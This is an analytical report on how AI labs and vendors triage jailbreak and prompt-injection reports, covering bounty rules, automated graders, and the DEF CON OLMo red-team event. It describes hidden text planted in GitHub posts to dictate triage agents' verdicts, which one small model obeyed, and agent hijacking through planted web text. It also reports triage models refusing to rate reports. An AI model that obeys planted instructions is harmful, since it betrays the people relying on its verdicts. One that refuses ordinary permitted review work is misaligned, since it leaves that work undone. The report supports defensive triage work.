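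Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that reports involving AI were more complete but not necessarily more valid. The odds that a report was valid were more than twice as high if the reporter had used AI to reproduce the bug, while using it to write the report made no clear difference. But maintainers rejected 24% of AI-generated reproductions, compared with 5% of others, so reviewers should run a demonstration before relying on it.

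### Elastic's triage agent

Elastic, a company that makes search and security software, received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the system the company built with Anthropic's Claude to do most of this work.

HackerOne's AI screens the reports first. Claude then works through eight stages, which include deciding whether the behavior is intended, scoring its severity, and recommending what to do. In the most important stage, Claude assesses who could realistically carry out the attack and whether they would gain anything they didn't already have. In a second review, an AI reads the original report and makes its own assessment before it sees the first analysis. If the two assessments fundamentally differ, the report goes to an engineer.

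The system rejects about 70% of reports at this point. For many of the others, it builds a temporary copy of the affected product, follows the reporter's steps, and destroys the copy after 30 minutes. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw. The system posts its findings as an internal comment, and an engineer decides whether to close the report, contact the reporter or ask for a fix. Analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report, and reproduction adds $0.80 to $4.90.

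Elastic says the system agreed with its engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. That is promising, but like GPT-5's 82%, the figure doesn't distinguish between accepting invalid reports and closing valid ones. If 300 of 1,000 reports are valid and the system disagrees with engineers on 150, it might have forwarded 150 invalid reports, which would waste some time, or closed half of the valid ones. Elastic doesn't give the split. In an earlier trial on 300 reports, five rounds of corrections raised accuracy from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. If precision means the share of accepted reports that engineers had also accepted, about a third of the system's acceptances were still wrong.

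Elastic was also testing its own tool, which runs on a workflow product it sells. It wrote rules to correct the tool's mistakes on the same 300 reports and later tuned the tool on its full history of 3,317 reports. If those included the 764 reports, the 85% figure is probably too high. When Elastic published the results in August, it had no accuracy figures for new reports.

The account is more convincing about failures, because a company has little reason to invent them. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of the tool repeated the reporter's framing without checking it. Other problems appeared in the full history but not in the trial on 300 reports, such as rejecting too many reports of one common type of website flaw. A lab that tests a tool mostly on reports of scams and rude answers could similarly miss that the tool handles biology reports badly.

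Splunk, another software company, has a triage tool that can call a report a duplicate or false positive only if it finds positive evidence for that. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the tool leaves the case open. Nitu writes in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that the tool proposes a verdict up to 20 times faster than a person. Nitu gives no accuracy figure and argues that "99% confidence" means nothing without a defined set of cases and known answers. Splunk's rule seems right for serious jailbreak claims, but applying it to minor ones could leave a lab with thousands of open cases.

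### What a lab can automate for jailbreaks

Rerunning the prompt is the easiest part of triage to automate, but the software should have more than two possible results. HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment* describes an automated tester that returns "successful," "unsuccessful" or, when the report lacks necessary details, for example, "inconclusive." The tester never closes a report by itself. A lab should use "inconclusive" when it doesn't have the full conversation or can't access the reporter's version of the product.

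Matching duplicates is harder. HackerOne's *Agentic Duplicate Detection* describes a system that compares the type of flaw, the method, the root cause and the exact part of the website affected. It treats two reports of the same type of flaw at different web addresses as separate. A jailbreak has no address, and its root cause may be unknown. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about a public contest to make AI agents break their rules, grouped successful attacks by text similarity. This found templates that people had reused with small changes, but it could miss the same trick written in completely different words.

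A lab can use text similarity to flag possible duplicates, then apply HackerOne's single-fix rule by testing whether the fix for the first report also resolves the second. If an old jailbreak starts working again after a model update, the lab should treat a report of it as new. HackerOne treats software flaws that return after a fix the same way.

AI can also do the first grading. Participants in the contest made about 1.8 million attempts, so the organizers used automatic judges first and had experts at government AI institutes review difficult appeals. But participants had no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly counted a failed attempt as a success. If the judges had made this mistake on only 1% of failed attempts, they would have produced more than 17,000 false successes, compared with the roughly 62,000 successes the organizers counted. Labs should therefore check samples of both accepted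 and rejected reports.

Automated graders can also miss harmful answers. FAR.AI, a safety research group, compared its automated grading with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), and the two agreed 89% of the time. The automated system wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of harmful ones (33% in biology and 11.4% in hacking). This balance makes sense for a public ranking, which shouldn't accuse a company unfairly. In triage, it would mean overlooking a third of harmful biology answers, so a specialist should also read some of the answers the grader passed as harmless.

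Grading works best when the lab knows the questions in advance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic testing program in which people try to find one technique that gets detailed answers to eight set questions. An AI scores each answer against a prepared rubric, and an answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. An outside report may concern a subject for which the lab has no rubric, but the lab could still rerun a suspected universal jailbreak on its own standard questions and grade those answers.

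### Reports that attack their reader

An AI that reads reports is exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text it reads. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 143 million posts on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, for hidden text aimed at AI systems. It found 43 attacks, and 17 of them targeted agents that sort incoming reports. Eight tried to dictate an agent's verdict, for example by claiming that someone had already approved the report.

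Nakibly and Babo then replayed the attacks on five current models without letting them carry out any action. Four never followed the attacks' instructions. The fifth, a small, fast model from OpenAI, did so in 8 of the 43 attacks, including half of those meant to dictate a verdict. Companies are likely to use such cheap models to sort large numbers of reports. Nakibly and Babo tried each attack only once on each model, so the true rates could be higher.

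Removing the hidden text stopped all the attacks. A lab can't remove such text from jailbreak reports, because the text that manipulates a model is often the evidence. Even an honest report could therefore mislead the AI that reads it, and so could the model's answer when the lab reruns the prompt.

A model may also refuse to rate a report. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 posts, and still returned none for six of them after the researchers removed the attack. In Feng and colleagues' study, one small model refused to rate 70 of the 240 reports when it had only basic instructions. A triage model may be most likely to refuse the reports that describe the most dangerous behavior. The lab should have a person review every report the model refuses, and never count a refusal as a rejection of the report.

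The best protection is to limit what the model that reads reports can do. Elastic's agent can't send messages or close reports, and it doesn't have the password to the company's HackerOne account. A lab can go further and have an ordinary program run the reported prompt in an isolated copy of the product, then give the sorting model only the success rate and a few standard facts. Someone still has to grade the product's answers, and an AI grader can be manipulated too, so people should confirm the verdicts on serious claims. The lab can also test the system by regularly adding reports to the queue that it already knows how to sort, including some that contain harmless instructions to change the verdict.

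## What AI companies' published rules accept, exclude and promise

A report reaches a reviewer only if the company accepts reports of that kind. Many AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programs, and those that pay for jailbreak reports usually vet reporters first and require them to maintain secrecy.

### A survey of 264 AI vendors

Piao and colleagues took their list of 264 vendors from the AI product catalogs of Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's reporting rules in its website's security contact file, on the large bounty platforms, and through web searches. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36%). Another 21 offered little more than an email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a disclosure program that didn't pay.

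Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their rules, though about half of the companies that supply models did. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages, sorted them by theme, and counted how often the rules put each type of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
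| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors almost always accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security boundary, but they are much less willing to accept reports about what the model says. Three vendors accept jailbreaks, but only 11 took any position on them, so the sample is very small.

The vendors gave several reasons for excluding some kinds of AI flaws. Eight said such reports show too little impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the results don't reproduce, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the problem directly.

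The first two reasons fit the bank email well, since anyone can write such an email and a chatbot that writes emails will sometimes write bad ones. The last is a good reason not to promise a fix but a poor reason to refuse a report, because a lab that can't patch a dangerous behavior can still watch for it, suspend accounts or restrict access to the model. Anthropic lists the lack of a near-term fix as a reason to rate a hacking jailbreak as more severe.

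The survey probably understates what vendors accept in practice. Piao and colleagues put 115 vendors in a "silent" group whose rules don't address AI flaws, but one of them, the coding tool company Cursor, has patched a prompt injection flaw. Eight others, including OpenAI, excluded AI problems from their bounties but accepted unpaid reports of them through a separate form or address. The researchers also had no access to private programs, and their survey ends in August 2025.

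Its comparison with real incidents still suggests a gap between the problems that occur and those vendors accept reports about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents at these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, because journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive answer than a leaked file.

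### Where reports go at five companies

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, mainly covers agents, AI systems that act for a user by browsing the web or using other software. A reporter can earn a reward by showing that an outsider's text makes a user's agent leak private data or do something harmful at least 50% of the time. The program also covers leaks of OpenAI's own secrets and ways around account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, including reports that a model used rude language or gave information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it could take a specific step to fix them. Its safety and security teams triage submissions together. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for reports that recommend fixes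 for severe, consistently reproducible problems.

OpenAI pays for biological jailbreaks only in private campaigns with a deadline. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. A later campaign, for GPT-5.5, used five questions and covered only the model in the Codex desktop app. Someone who finds a similar weakness after the deadline, or in another product, has to report it another way.

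Anthropic's main bug bounty, under rules from May 2026, covers flaws in the company's code and infrastructure. Reporters must supply a working demonstration, and Anthropic may close unverified claims from scanners or AI tools as "not applicable." The rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and give an email address for reporting them.

Anthropic has a separate program for biological jailbreaks, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Reporters must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see the questions. Once accepted, they can report at any time and get free access to a test version with the same safeguards as Anthropic's latest, most advanced model.

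Anthropic opened a third program in 2026 for reports of jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with hacking. It pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer its terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher outside the paid programs has nowhere to disclose a biological, chemical or nuclear jailbreak safely. That claim seems too strong in Anthropic's case. Besides the email address, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form in January 2026 for universal biological jailbreaks, which the company described as a public route. Neither route guarantees a verdict, and it isn't clear whether the legal protection in Anthropic's bug bounty rules covers testing that the bounty excludes.

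Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of harmful actions by its AI products, leaks of users' data and theft of its models, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It excludes jailbreaks and directs people who find them to the feedback tools in its products. Google's reasons, which Piao and colleagues quote, are that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and may be impossible to fix completely.

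The first reason works when a user tricks a chatbot into insulting them. It fails for the bank email, whose victim was never in the session, and for weapon instructions. Product feedback has a practical advantage, because a report sent from inside the product can include the conversation and the model version. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they could only flag individual answers and couldn't describe a technique. The thumbs-down button also didn't confirm that anyone had received the complaint.

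In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety practices, found that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security and that xAI had no bounty for jailbreaks. As of August 2026, neither company's program covered jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. xAI, now SpaceXAI, directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

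The table compares these routes. A dash means that the rules and accounts described above don't specify a term.

| Route | What goes there | Who may submit | Proof required | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Agent hijacking, other harmful agent actions, account abuse | Public program | Hijacking must work at least 50% of the time | — |
| OpenAI biological campaigns | Universal jailbreaks of a named model | Accepted applicants, for a limited time | Answers to every set question for the top reward | Covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
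| Anthropic bug bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Public program | Steps to reproduce and a working demonstration | No disclosure until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic biological bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants, at any time | Detailed answers to private questions | Covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic cyber program | Hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | — | Reporter coordinates timing, then may publish |
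| Anthropic email address | Other jailbreaks and safety problems | Anyone | Enough detail to replicate the problem | — |
| Google AI bounty | Harmful agent actions, data leaks, model theft | Public program | Clear security impact for harmful actions | — |
| Google product feedback | Unsafe answers | Any user | None | — |
| Meta bounty | Privacy and security flaws, but not jailbreaks | Public program | Consistent reproduction | — |
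| SpaceXAI email address | Problems with its models | Anyone | — | — |

The stranger with the bank email can't earn a reward through any of these routes. The report belongs in Anthropic's general email inbox, because the company puts ordinary scams outside the scope of its hacking safeguards. At Google, it belongs in product feedback. These channels are probably the right level of attention for a bank email, but they may also receive a technique that works on far more harmful requests.

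Companies also change where they accept reports. Anthropic once ran a separate disclosure program for software flaws, then merged it into the bug bounty and stopped taking new reports at the old address. It promised to keep triaging the reports it had already received, and a lab that closes a reporting channel should do at least that.

### How much proof to ask for

OpenAI's 50% rule makes repairs easier to test. If a hijack works most of the time, engineers can see within a few attempts whether a change has stopped it. The rule also discourages reporters from running thousands of prompts and sending in the strangest result. Since OpenAI is paying for reports, it can reasonably ask for ones its engineers can use.

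*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the threshold is far too high because a terrorist group would need only one successful answer. It recommends a much lower threshold, or even a single reproducible case. It also quotes OpenAI's program rules, which are more flexible than the company's announcement. The rules accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is still high, but "the burden of proof is on the researcher" to show that the result wasn't a fluke. Someone who can hijack an agent 20% of the time therefore can't easily tell whether the report qualifies.

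The terrorist example is a poor fit for the 50% rule. OpenAI applies the rule to attacks on someone else's agent and excludes weapons jailbreaks from the program altogether, so a lower threshold wouldn't make them eligible.

The objection is stronger for agents than the post suggests. An attacker can plant text once on a popular website, and if 10,000 agents read it and it hijacks 5% of them, the attacker reaches 500 people. Reliability matters more when the attacker wants to reach one particular person, whose agent may visit the site only once. OpenAI could account for this by considering how many agents would plausibly read the text, as well as how often it works.

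The post's figures on rewards are weaker evidence that OpenAI is too strict. It lists six rewards and an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. Since $250 is the program's minimum, every reward in that period must have been the minimum. In *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, Quinn reported that the program's Bugcrowd page showed two rewards averaging $500 a few days after the launch. Both sets of figures can be correct only if the first rewards had dropped out of the three-month average by the time of the post. The post also dates the program from July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. Unless the program ran privately first, the six rewards came in much less time than the post implies.

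The rewards at launch weren't unusually small by OpenAI's standards. The older security bounty had paid 417 rewards, with a recent average of about $591. But two payments are too few for a good comparison, and none of these figures includes the number of reports OpenAI rejected. A low count could mean strict triage, few reporters or a fairly robust product. According to the post, the last explanation is the most likely.

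OpenAI can refuse to pay for a report of a hijack that works 20% of the time and still investigate and fix the problem, but OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement what happens to such a report. Anthropic's draft severity framework is clearer about hacking jailbreaks. It lets Anthropic raise a rating when one output is dangerous enough, even if the technique is unreliable.

Reporters can supply the original conversation and a count of attempts and successes, but the lab should do most of the repeated testing, because a reporter who keeps running a harmful prompt may break the company's usage rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a company's promise not to sue researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks it has excluded from its security program.

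In its biological program, Anthropic judges a jailbreak by the answers to its private questions, so an outsider can't show that a technique meets the standard without first joining the program. Anthropic has to run that test itself for reports that come through the public form or by email.

### Whether labs should grade their own jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave distrust the grading because a lab has reasons to rate a jailbreak as minor. The lab may have claimed publicly that outside testers couldn't break its safeguards, and a high grade may oblige it to pay. They also cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading labs before release. Even with those contacts, it finds that labs listen but dispute severity, set their own dates for fixes, and don't guarantee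 any action.

Disputes over severity don't by themselves show that labs grade unfairly. Reporters want rewards and attention, so they have reason to overrate their findings, and FAR.AI is a party to the disputes it describes. Someone without a stake would have to regrade a sample of reports to find out whether labs tend to rate severity too low or too high.

Outsiders have similar difficulty checking a lab's claim that it has fixed something. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reports a researcher's complaint that Anthropic marked a jailbreak "resolved," that the same prompts later worked again, and that nobody answered when the researcher wrote back. The article gives only the researcher's side. If the account is right, the original fix may have failed or a later model update may have undone it, and the researcher cannot tell which.

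The second objection concerns secrecy. People in Anthropic's biological program may disclose that it exists and that they take part, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic, however, may use, share or publish what they submit indefinitely. OpenAI's terms for its biological program, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications." If a technique works on several companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one company can't be sure of being allowed to tell the others.

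The companies have a serious case for much of this secrecy. A jailbreak may have no complete fix and may also work on another company's model, so publishing it after 90 days could help attackers for much longer than it helps anyone else. In biology, the set questions reveal which steps the lab considers most dangerous, and a detailed rubric may contain part of the answer. Reporters who knew the questions in advance could also tune a technique to pass them without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has good reason to check who participants are, because it gives them free access to a test version for attacking its safeguards.

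Labs also have practical reasons to control who takes part and how reports are graded. When Anthropic launched its first jailbreak bounty in 2024, it limited the initial phase to invited researchers so that it could refine its process and give timely, constructive feedback. An open program might have brought in more findings, but also the long queues and invalid reports that software bug bounties struggle with. It is reasonable for the lab to have some say in grading, because it pays the rewards and has the best access to its own safeguards.

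Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix could cause serious harm. They would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected labs. This seems better balanced than the present agreements. Customers and other researchers learn something important from a sentence such as "we found a universal jailbreak in March, and the company blocked it in June", and it gives an attacker very little.

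They also want labs to publish rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to judge a finding's severity. Anthropic has published draft criteria for jailbreaks related to hacking, so at least one lab thinks it can do this safely in one field. A biology rubric would need more care, but it could describe what makes an answer complete or useful without listing the correct steps, and the lab could keep the question set private.

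Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about hacking than biology because the US government put pressure on it over Fable 5, not because the risks differ. The timing supports this, since the open program followed the government's intervention. But the risks do differ, because defenders can fix a software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, while they have no comparable way to protect the public once a usable weapon recipe spreads. Both explanations could be partly true.

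### The clearinghouse proposal

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modeled on CERT/CC's work with software flaws. It would check reporters' identities, receive jailbreaks all year, and grade them by a standard that all the leading labs helped write. Outside specialists would examine the most serious answers the jailbreaks produced. The clearinghouse would notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then allow a limited period for repairs. Afterward, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that the labs support, and release statistics on how severe the jailbreaks were and how long repairs took.

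This would solve some problems that no lab can solve alone. A reporter wouldn't need to work out which companies to contact, and a company couldn't keep a finding from its competitors' safety teams. Consistent grades would also make it easier to compare how quickly labs respond to equally serious reports.

The clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and governments would want to steal. It would often need the labs' help to reproduce a report, because only they have the logs and the current safeguards. A fixed period before publication is also hard to set, because a complete fix may never exist. Grading every report before passing it on could delay the most urgent ones, but staff could forward grave claims immediately and grade them afterward.

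FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, can already send submissions directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, though labs still have to cooperate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to say how much they use this arrangement.

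An appeals process, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest, would take far less to set up than a clearinghouse. An independent expert would regrade disputed reports. A lab could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in its published statistics. The results would provide some evidence on whether labs grade reports too low. The expert should also see a sample of closed reports that nobody contested.

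### Reports that fit two teams or several labs

Suppose a web page contains hidden text that makes a customer's agent email private files to a stranger. Security engineers could limit what the agent can send, and the model team could train it to ignore such text. OpenAI's shared triage suits this case because either team can take the report and pass it to the other. Where the teams work separately, each may decide the problem belongs to the other and close the report as out of scope. A lab can prevent this by giving the report one owner, keeping its original arrival date when it moves between teams, and allowing it to be closed as out of scope only after another team has accepted it or a manager has agreed that no team should.

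The lab should also forward misdirected reports itself. If a biologist sends a universal jailbreak to the software bounty and the lab only replies with the correct email address, the right team won't see the report unless the biologist sends it again. The biologist hasn't signed the private program's nondisclosure agreement, so the lab should ask about confidentiality separately. It should start testing right away and continue even if the biologist doesn't sign.

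Anthropic warns that it will probably close some reports about Claude Code, its coding tool, as duplicates. These are reports of commands that get past the tool's permission prompt, when a broader repair already under way will fix the problem. Closing them saves effort as long as someone retests each reported command after the repair and reopens the report if the command still gets past the prompt.

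Whether reporters can warn other labs about a shared weakness depends heavily on which route they used first. Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar software flaws to other organizations, and its cyber program gives people the same freedom for jailbreaks. Its biological program and OpenAI's have no equally clear permission. Until they do, a second lab may not hear about a shared weakness because the reporter signed an agreement with the first. The labs could fix this with a standard clause that lets reporters contact the safety team of any affected developer in confidence.

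Many people use a model through another company's product. If an airline's chatbot writes the bank email, the airline may have no way for customers to report AI problems, and the customer may not know whose model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the developer and direct people to its reporting rules. Forwarding is better for triage if the airline includes its instructions to the model and its safety settings, because the lab needs both to reproduce what the customer saw.

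## A live test: 200 reports on one language model at DEF CON

Companies publish rules for reports about their models but rarely show how they apply them. The fullest public record of a team sorting such reports still dates from August 2024, when hackers tested a language model at DEF CON in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, acted as the vendor and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

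AI Village, which organized the event, had run a contest the year before in which people hunted for single bad answers. *Generative Red Team 3*, the group's own later account, says that contest uncovered no unknown flaws. In 2024 AI Village asked for evidence that OLMo behaved differently from its model card, the document in which a developer says what a model is for and how well it performs. The organizers had deliberately written a card with few details and some claims too ambitious to be true, so participants had plenty to find.

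### How the panel judged a report

The judges rated each report in three ways, which AI Village's *Rubric* compares to a crude CVSS score.

| Rating | What the judges had to decide | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Whether the behavior violates the model card and warrants a change to the card or the model | Violation |
| Consistency | Whether a published evaluation already covers the behavior | Unknown, meaning that none does |
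| Evidence | Whether the reporter built the dataset soundly and its statistics support the claim | Adequate and sound |

McGregor and colleagues describe consistency differently, as whether the behavior violates the documentation, which is hard to tell apart from significance. Under the rubric, someone could still challenge a published test result, but the judges would want stronger proof. As evidence, the judges wanted to know how the reporter had chosen and altered the prompts, and how many there were.

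Judging a report this way is like a small peer review, and the panel couldn't give all 200 reports that much attention. It started with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. The panel returned most reports to participants at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The most common problem was that the participant had given one example of a kind of failure the panel already knew about.

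This resembles the quick first look that makes sense in theory, except that the panel sent weak reports back for more work. A participant could therefore correct a hasty judgment by returning with better evidence, but only if they had the time and patience to try again.

### One failing prompt and a systematic flaw

AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that even a model that behaves properly 99% of the time will eventually give a patient person a bad answer. If the developer has already published the failure rate, one more bad answer adds nothing. The panel wanted reporters to identify systematic flaws, meaning either a kind of request on which OLMo failed more often than its model card indicated or a hazardous use that the card should have warned against.

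The contest website required at least 20 runs of a prompt before anyone could submit a report, but a prompt that works 20 times out of 20 may exploit a quirk of one sentence. If OLMo fails on 20 different requests of the same kind, the weakness is probably broader.

The panel's standard suits a team deciding whether to amend a document, but not one assessing a claim about a chemical weapon, where even a rare success matters.

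### Fifty dollars for a prompt, five hundred for a pattern

Many participants were used to software security, where one working demonstration proves a bug. After half a day of judging, the panel changed the rewards to suit the reports people were sending. A report that showed a need to change the model card now earned $500, ten times the original amount. A single prompt that produced a violation earned $50, along with advice to look for a broader pattern. The panel went back over all the reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

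People can produce single-prompt jailbreaks in bulk, and 200 of them at $50 each would have emptied the prize pool. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, though a reporter could still earn $500 for one by demonstrating a general failure. The stranger's bank email might have earned $50 on the first day but would have earned nothing on the second.

Before the event, the panel warned in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* that it wasn't interested in a small collection of jailbreak examples. People sent them anyway, so a lab shouldn't expect clear rules alone to keep out reports it doesn't want.

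McGregor and colleagues still recommend some recognition for single examples, with limits, because the $50 rewards gave people a sense of progress. That seems reasonable, and the limit matters more than the size of the reward. A lab could pay each person once per technique, or offer public credit instead of money. Either would leave people little reason to mass-produce variations.

### What feedback achieved

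One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the "security engineer", began with single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. His winnings and methods match those of Dustin Farley, who was fairly new to AI, missed the opening session, and later wrote about the weekend in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*.

The panel told Farley, in reply to an early report, that he was on to something. It asked him to quote the part of the model card he thought was wrong and to compare the card's failure rate with the one he observed. If the card gives a 10% failure rate and the reporter measures 30%, for example, failures are three times as common as documented. Farley went to the judges' table and asked what a model card was. He then added nine prompts and the percentage of bad answers, and by the end of the day he had won four $50 rewards.

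That night he ran 20 different prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at 3 a.m. The judges asked for more data. He sent further prompts, including ones that hadn't worked, and won $500 after another round of revisions. The Allen Institute added a warning to OLMo's model card that one way of altering prompts could reduce the model's refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%, which would let about three times as many through. By Sunday, Farley had earned $2,350, made up of two $500 rewards, seven $50 rewards and a $1,000 prize for his body of work.

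This is encouraging, but Farley is one very persistent person who could walk up to the judges. People who gave up after a first rejection didn't leave a similar account. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without staff there to work through problems in person, and a lab with thousands of reporters can't offer that to everyone.

Some of the help would take little work, however. Farley wanted an example of a good report, and McGregor and colleagues say that many participants struggled to understand what the panel would accept. A lab could publish one accepted and one rejected report with the reviewers' comments. Farley also wanted triage to continue after the conference. One of his last reports failed because he had left out the statistics and ran out of time to add them, so the panel may have missed a real flaw. A lab has no closing day, so it can leave such a report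 open.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single report, which described a flaw that required no jailbreak. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he describes asking OLMo to summarize laws that don't exist, which it did by inventing their contents. He submitted eight prompts, then wrote 12 more when the panel asked for 20 in total. The institute then added a warning that the model might accidentally give professional advice and couldn't replace a qualified professional.

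The institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the participants hadn't received. On a software platform, a reviewer might have closed the report as a known issue. The panel was right to accept the report, because people can only be expected to rely on documentation they can see. McGregor and colleagues expect the new warning to help responsible users, but nobody tested how many users read model cards, so its effect is uncertain.

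### A filter that only asked the model to refuse

OLMo ran alongside a safeguard classifier called WildGuard, and most reports concerned this filtering. While reviewing them, the panel found that the organizers had connected the two models more permissively than expected. When WildGuard flagged something, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. OLMo could still answer, which made jailbreaks easier.

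Many reports therefore reflected, directly or indirectly, the same design choice. The participants couldn't have known this, because they had no information about how the parts fitted together. Their reports could be accurate about the product they tested but misleading about OLMo or WildGuard when used elsewhere.

When a lab receives a cluster of reports that a safeguard is failing, it should check how the safeguard is connected before it studies the individual prompts. If one configuration change stops most of the reported behavior, the lab avoids many separate investigations. It should then rerun the remaining prompts, since some will probably expose other weaknesses.

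### Complete logs and selective evidence

The event's software recorded every prompt and every answer, so a reporter couldn't show the panel only the failures. Ten bad answers would be a 50% failure rate if the reporter had sent 20 malicious requests, well above the 10% on OLMo's card, but only 5% if the reporter had sent 200.

Spot checks showed that the data in several submissions didn't support the reporter's argument. McGregor and colleagues say that a company would block people who submitted such reports. They favor a reputation system like the one Bugcrowd offers its commercial clients, which filters submissions by the reporter's past success. Blocking seems too harsh for a first offense, since many participants were learning statistics as they went, and a reputation filter would again penalize newcomers.

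Even complete logs may not show every prompt a participant tried. OLMo is open, so a participant could have tested hundreds of prompts on a private copy and brought only the successful ones to the event. Someone reporting to a lab could do the same if a technique works on both an open model and the lab's model. The lab can address this by testing the technique on new requests of the same kind that it writes itself.

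### Who can judge an answer

The judges often had to decide whether an answer was harmful, which could depend on the user's intentions or on local law and custom. They looked up whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and they consulted legal experts who happened to be there. After the first day, the organizers accepted reports only in English because the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. That rule was practical for a weekend, but a lab that sells its model worldwide would shut out reports from many of its users if it did the same.

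Participants also had no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their grading in the report's free text. The automatic scoring tools proved more confusing than useful. McGregor and colleagues consider a labeling feature the most powerful addition organizers could make. It would let a judge check a sample of the reporter's labels instead of grading the answers from scratch.

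They also argue that a company that lacks the expertise to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This would be a sensible precaution for a narrow, high-risk use. If the company did this widely, people would lose a lot of harmless help with medicine or law because it hadn't hired enough reviewers. Consulting outside specialists would usually be a better solution.

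### How far the results carry over

Nobody has measured how many of the returned reports described real flaws. Participants could appeal to independent experts, but McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of appeals or their results. The organizers promised in AI Village's announcement to publish every report, appeal and answer. A second panel could use such records to regrade the rejected reports, which would be more informative than another contest of the same size.

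The model card was also an imperfect standard. AI Village later wrote that some of the evaluations behind such cards were faulty and could give false assurance. If the card overstated how often OLMo refused harmful requests, a reporter could show a "violation" without finding anything unusual about the prompts. An understated refusal rate could lead a judge to dismiss a real weakness as normal.

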